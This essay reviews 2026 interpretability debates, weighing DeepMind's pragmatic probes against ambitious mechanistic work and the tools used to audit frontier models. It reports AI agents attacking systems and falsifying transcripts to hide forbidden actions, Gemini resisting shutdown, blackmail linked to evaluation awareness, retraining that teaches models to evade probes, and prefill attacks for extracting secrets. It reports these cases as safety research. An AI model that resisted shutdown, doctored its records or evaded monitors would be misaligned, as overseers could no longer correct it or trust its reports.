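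One reason for the change is that reading what models write is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind's shutdown investigation was easy because Gemini's confusion was obvious from what it wrote. If a model reached the same decision without writing out its reasoning, researchers following DeepMind's advice might soon have to turn to its activations.

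The other main reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has to work out what caused these incidents and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

This reason doesn't favour measurement over explanation, because an account of why a model attacked a website is an explanation, even if it covers only one event and leaves most of the network unexplained. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms is no longer the primary focus of Lindsey's team, but the team is continuing basic research, at several levels of abstraction, on how models think and how they generalise from training.

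Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which seems right given how often natural language autoencoders make up details.

The two laboratories also differ in how they work. As Google DeepMind describes it, Lindsey's group of five starts with an interesting question, tries many tools, and uses an objective task mainly to check the result at the end. The group's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. If the researchers had been rewarded for producing more misbehaviour, they might have found a vector that just made the model worse. Several vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the group had to keep exploring to understand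 what was happening.

DeepMind usually advises exploring for about two weeks and then looking for a proxy task. It thinks Lindsey's group can safely be more relaxed about this than a student studying a two-year-old open model, because the group's members have unusually good judgement and are among the first to see inside each new Claude model, so almost anything they look at may be new.

### Would Darwin have had a proxy task?

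DeepMind's statement prompted a long argument in the comments. A commenter whom others call Richard objected to choosing research by its expected impact. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would affect the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans that would work within ten years, they might have done something else.

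Richard's worry applies to AI safety research more broadly. He distinguishes engineering approaches, which try to make models somewhat safer, from scientific approaches, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He thinks engineering could reduce the risk, but only with luck, and that it can also do harm. He considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two robustly good areas of AI safety.

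Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the kind of incremental work Richard was criticising, and that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity helped to create powerful AI, so it is not a reliable guide to what is safe. Richard answered that early AI researchers did try to understand cognition, but the field later put this aside in favour of scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to make such a history fit one's theory afterwards.

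Newton and Darwin show that research driven by curiosity can matter enormously, but not how often it does, because we have no list of the people who spent their lives on equally deep questions and found nothing. Google DeepMind's team accepts that the biggest discoveries may come this way and that some researchers should keep trying, though its members disagree about how many. Its claim is about what the next researcher should work on, and it suspects that too many researchers choose basic science because they enjoy it.

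The available numbers give this some support. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These are rough estimates of overlapping groups (Lee Sharkey appears in both), and they predate Anthropic's announcement. Headcount also doesn't show which group would benefit more from another person.

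Four days after DeepMind's statement, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. DeepMind objects that such models are costly, which is hard to dispute. But the models show that some of the difficulty of explaining a network comes from how it was trained, which researchers may be able to change. David Bau also wrote a reply to DeepMind, *In Defense of Curiosity*.

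I think the best argument for explanation is that it could help with problems for which nobody can yet write a proxy task. Proxy tasks, like probes, require someone to know in advance what to look for. If a future model develops a kind of reasoning that people have no name for, detectors for deception, evaluation awareness and reward hacking might all miss it. Researchers who understood how the model reached its decisions would have a better chance of noticing. SAEs and written descriptions can also reveal unexpected things, so this argument supports open-ended discovery as much as circuits, but circuits could show what those things do.

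Methods that succeed on today's models may also fail on smarter ones. In a prefill attack, a researcher tries to get a secret out of a model by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. DeepMind says these attacks turned out to be the best available way to do this. A commenter expects them to stop working once models learn to recognise the trick, and suggests testing methods on models deliberately taught about it. A defender of DeepMind's approach agrees that such purpose-built models can be useful for testing one narrow prediction, but doubts that discoveries made by exploring them freely would apply elsewhere. Researchers have to guess what future models will be like whether they use ordinary models or purpose-built ones.

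Much of this dispute depends on timelines. If dangerous systems arrive within five years and resemble current ones, a theory that takes twenty years to develop will come too late. If they arrive later, or work very differently, today's probes may be useless and general principles may be much more useful. Google DeepMind says people who expect a very different kind of AI have reason to be less excited by its approach, though it would still study the best current models.

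Another commenter argued that if timelines are too short for the science, some researchers could work on policies to lengthen them. AI agents might also speed up the research, if people can check the agents' explanations.

### Is there anything short enough to understand?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large neural networks probably have no explanation that people can use. If so, spending more time looking for one will not help. They compare a network to the weather. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule, because a system with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts is easier to understand at a higher level.

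They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a person to hold a complete explanation of it in mind. Its weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation of that length would have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. If such a short description captured what the model does, they reason, nobody would have needed such a large model. Any usable explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the exceptions, which are often where the danger is.

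Finally, they point to the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to do one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts did it less well. In a 2021 study, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT followed a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers switched to another dataset.

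The argument about size is a convincing reason to doubt that an entire model can be summarised in one paragraph, but few researchers want such a summary. Engineers can't keep an operating system's whole source code in mind, but they can find bugs by reading the relevant part. For the small network that adds modulo 113, a paragraph of trigonometry explains nearly everything the network does. It is harder to tell whether a large model has relevant parts that can be read separately. Studies have found many circuits for one task, and much the same components in the circuits for different tasks. These findings are a better reason for pessimism than the model's size.

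The point about exceptions is stronger. DeepMind has a similar picture of networks, in which some readable structure drives the main features of their behaviour and there is also a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It thinks interpretability's successes have come from the readable part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest.

But Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working top-down with representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. This also leaves out exceptions, because a single direction is an even shorter summary than a circuit. Google's probe for cyberattacks, for example, missed many of those disguised as stories. Google could at least measure how many the probe missed, whereas researchers have no comparable error rate for what an explanation of a large model omits. Even with a probe, they can only measure errors on the kinds of exception they have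 thought of.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that individual components can't be very informative, because a model often keeps most of its behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. But backup components could explain this result. They make circuits harder to find, but a component that has a backup may still have a describable function.

In May 2025, they described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". Since then, Anthropic has used descriptions of Claude's activations to help trace its unexpected replies in Russian to mistranslated training data. This result is evidence against dismissing interpretability altogether. But it didn't require finding a circuit, so it does little to defend the mechanistic research they were mainly criticising.

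Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Gao mostly about how tractable a complete explanation is. They could all agree that one would be valuable and still disagree about whether anyone should look for it. An explanation that predicted a frontier model's behaviour on strange inputs better than people could by reading those inputs would be strong evidence for Gao's side. No result so far comes close to this for a whole frontier model.

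### Two scoreboards

DeepMind's approach has also drawn an objection from people who want more emphasis on understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then compete on practical tasks against methods that don't require it. The projects that survive are those that beat the alternatives, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. In theory, researchers judge their work by both understanding and results, but in practice results come to matter more. The essay advises them to commit to one or the other.

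Judging interpretability research by how well it predicts a network's answers could discourage work on mechanisms. For example, a probe could have won a contest to predict the answers of the network that adds modulo 113, so the contest would have given nobody a reason to look for the trigonometry the network uses. A research group that had to win such contests every few months would probably have given up looking for it.

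Google DeepMind argues that proxy tasks can test understanding. Researchers can try to find a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model, or predict what an intervention will do before they run it. In the shutdown case, researchers predicted that clarifying the instruction would stop the model's resistance, and it did. DeepMind also wants evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, if a vector made from prompts about tests changes how often the model attempts blackmail, that is stronger evidence of evaluation awareness than an SAE feature whose examples all seem to be about tests.

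I find this answer persuasive for explanations of particular behaviours, but understanding tasks are hard to design well. *Pando* showed that a good guess about how the researchers built the test can raise the score on such a task.

The essay singles out natural language autoencoders as failing on both counts. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts that researchers are trying to monitor. Both criticisms are accurate, but the tool doesn't fail on the practical count, because the auditing agents that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested found a hidden objective more often with the autoencoder than without it.

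The underlying disagreement is whether success at a task is good evidence of understanding. One commenter on DeepMind's statement suggested an exception for research that has no proxy task, provided the researchers explain why a proxy is hard to find and why the work is worthwhile anyway. That seems sensible, though other researchers would have to judge an argument when they would normally judge a result.

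### What happens after a detector fires?

If a probe flags a request for help with a weapon, the developer can refuse the request. A flag for deception by the model itself is harder to act on. The developer could stop the task, but would still have to decide whether to keep using the model and how to correct it.

Retraining the model until the probe stops firing is risky, because the model may learn to evade the probe. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites work in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. Doing so required either access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer who retrains against its own probe has both, though an outside attacker may have neither. Boxo's view that measurement only postpones the work of understanding is more convincing here than it was for validating a probe, because the developer needs to know what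 to change.

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows the limits of working without such tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, they worked mainly from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were small, but it couldn't rule out better forgeries that it had missed.

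Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. He thinks the omission is partly because tools for reading such long, complicated episodes are still immature. The investigators also couldn't send prompts to the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody knows whether examining the activations would have settled anything.

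A simpler tool might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier, had it been running. The incident is therefore a reason to have simple detectors for stopping attacks, even ones that only read text, as well as better tools for finding out afterwards why the agents did it.

How much explanation a developer needs therefore depends on where the cause lies. Finding a conflict in the prompt was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, and finding faulty training data was enough to explain Claude's replies in Russian. Neither explanation required identifying a circuit. If a model learned to deceive because deception was rewarded in training, there might be no single sentence or document to fix, and knowing the mechanism could be much more valuable. Researchers don't yet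 have a case in which identifying a circuit led to such a repair in a frontier model.

### Can either agenda support a claim of safety?

A developer that releases a model may want to argue that it is safe, which is harder than catching one instance of bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, among other things, that the company's most capable models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to make models misbehave, an analysis of how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Interpretability can contribute to that assessment, but the claim doesn't rest on a complete explanation of any model. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which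 would make good behaviour on tests weaker evidence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

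Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

An argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, so developers will need other evidence. Better detectors could help, but only if someone knows how often they miss. Write p for the initial probability that a model is misaligned, d for the probability that a detector would fire if it were, and f for the probability that it would fire if the model were fine. If the detector stays silent, the probability of misalignment becomes

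p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 10% and f is 5%. If a detector that catches 95% of misaligned models raises no alarm, the probability that the model is misaligned falls to about 0.6%. If the detector catches only 10% of them, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. Researchers have no confirmed cases of spontaneous strategic deception to measure d with, so they may not know which of these detectors they have.

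A complete explanation could in principle avoid this problem. If researchers knew every way a model could decide to act, they could look for dangerous ones without waiting for an alarm. But nobody has a complete explanation of a large model, and a partial one might leave out the dangerous mechanism.

Nanda's team accepts that it won't be able to prove a model safe. Henry quotes Nanda's description of interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", useful if it provides some information and fails in different cases from the other layers. For a developer that wants to reduce risk, this is a strong argument for probes, even mediocre ones. Someone who thinks a model should not be released until misalignment has been ruled out will find it much less satisfying, and may think the ambitious research that DeepMind has made a lower priority is still necessary. More benchmark results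 won't settle the disagreement, because the two sides would still require different levels of confidence before release.

It also matters who has to be confident. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a material risk "even within the next six to 18 months" of AI systems that might prevail in a conflict with humanity. Henry reports that Christiano asked for visibility. Much of the evidence needed to judge the danger is inside the companies, and the public depends on a few outside reviewers. Only people with access from the developer can run a probe or trace a circuit in a closed model. Even if Anthropic had an instrument good enough to convince its own staff, reviewers with only a written report could not check its readings.
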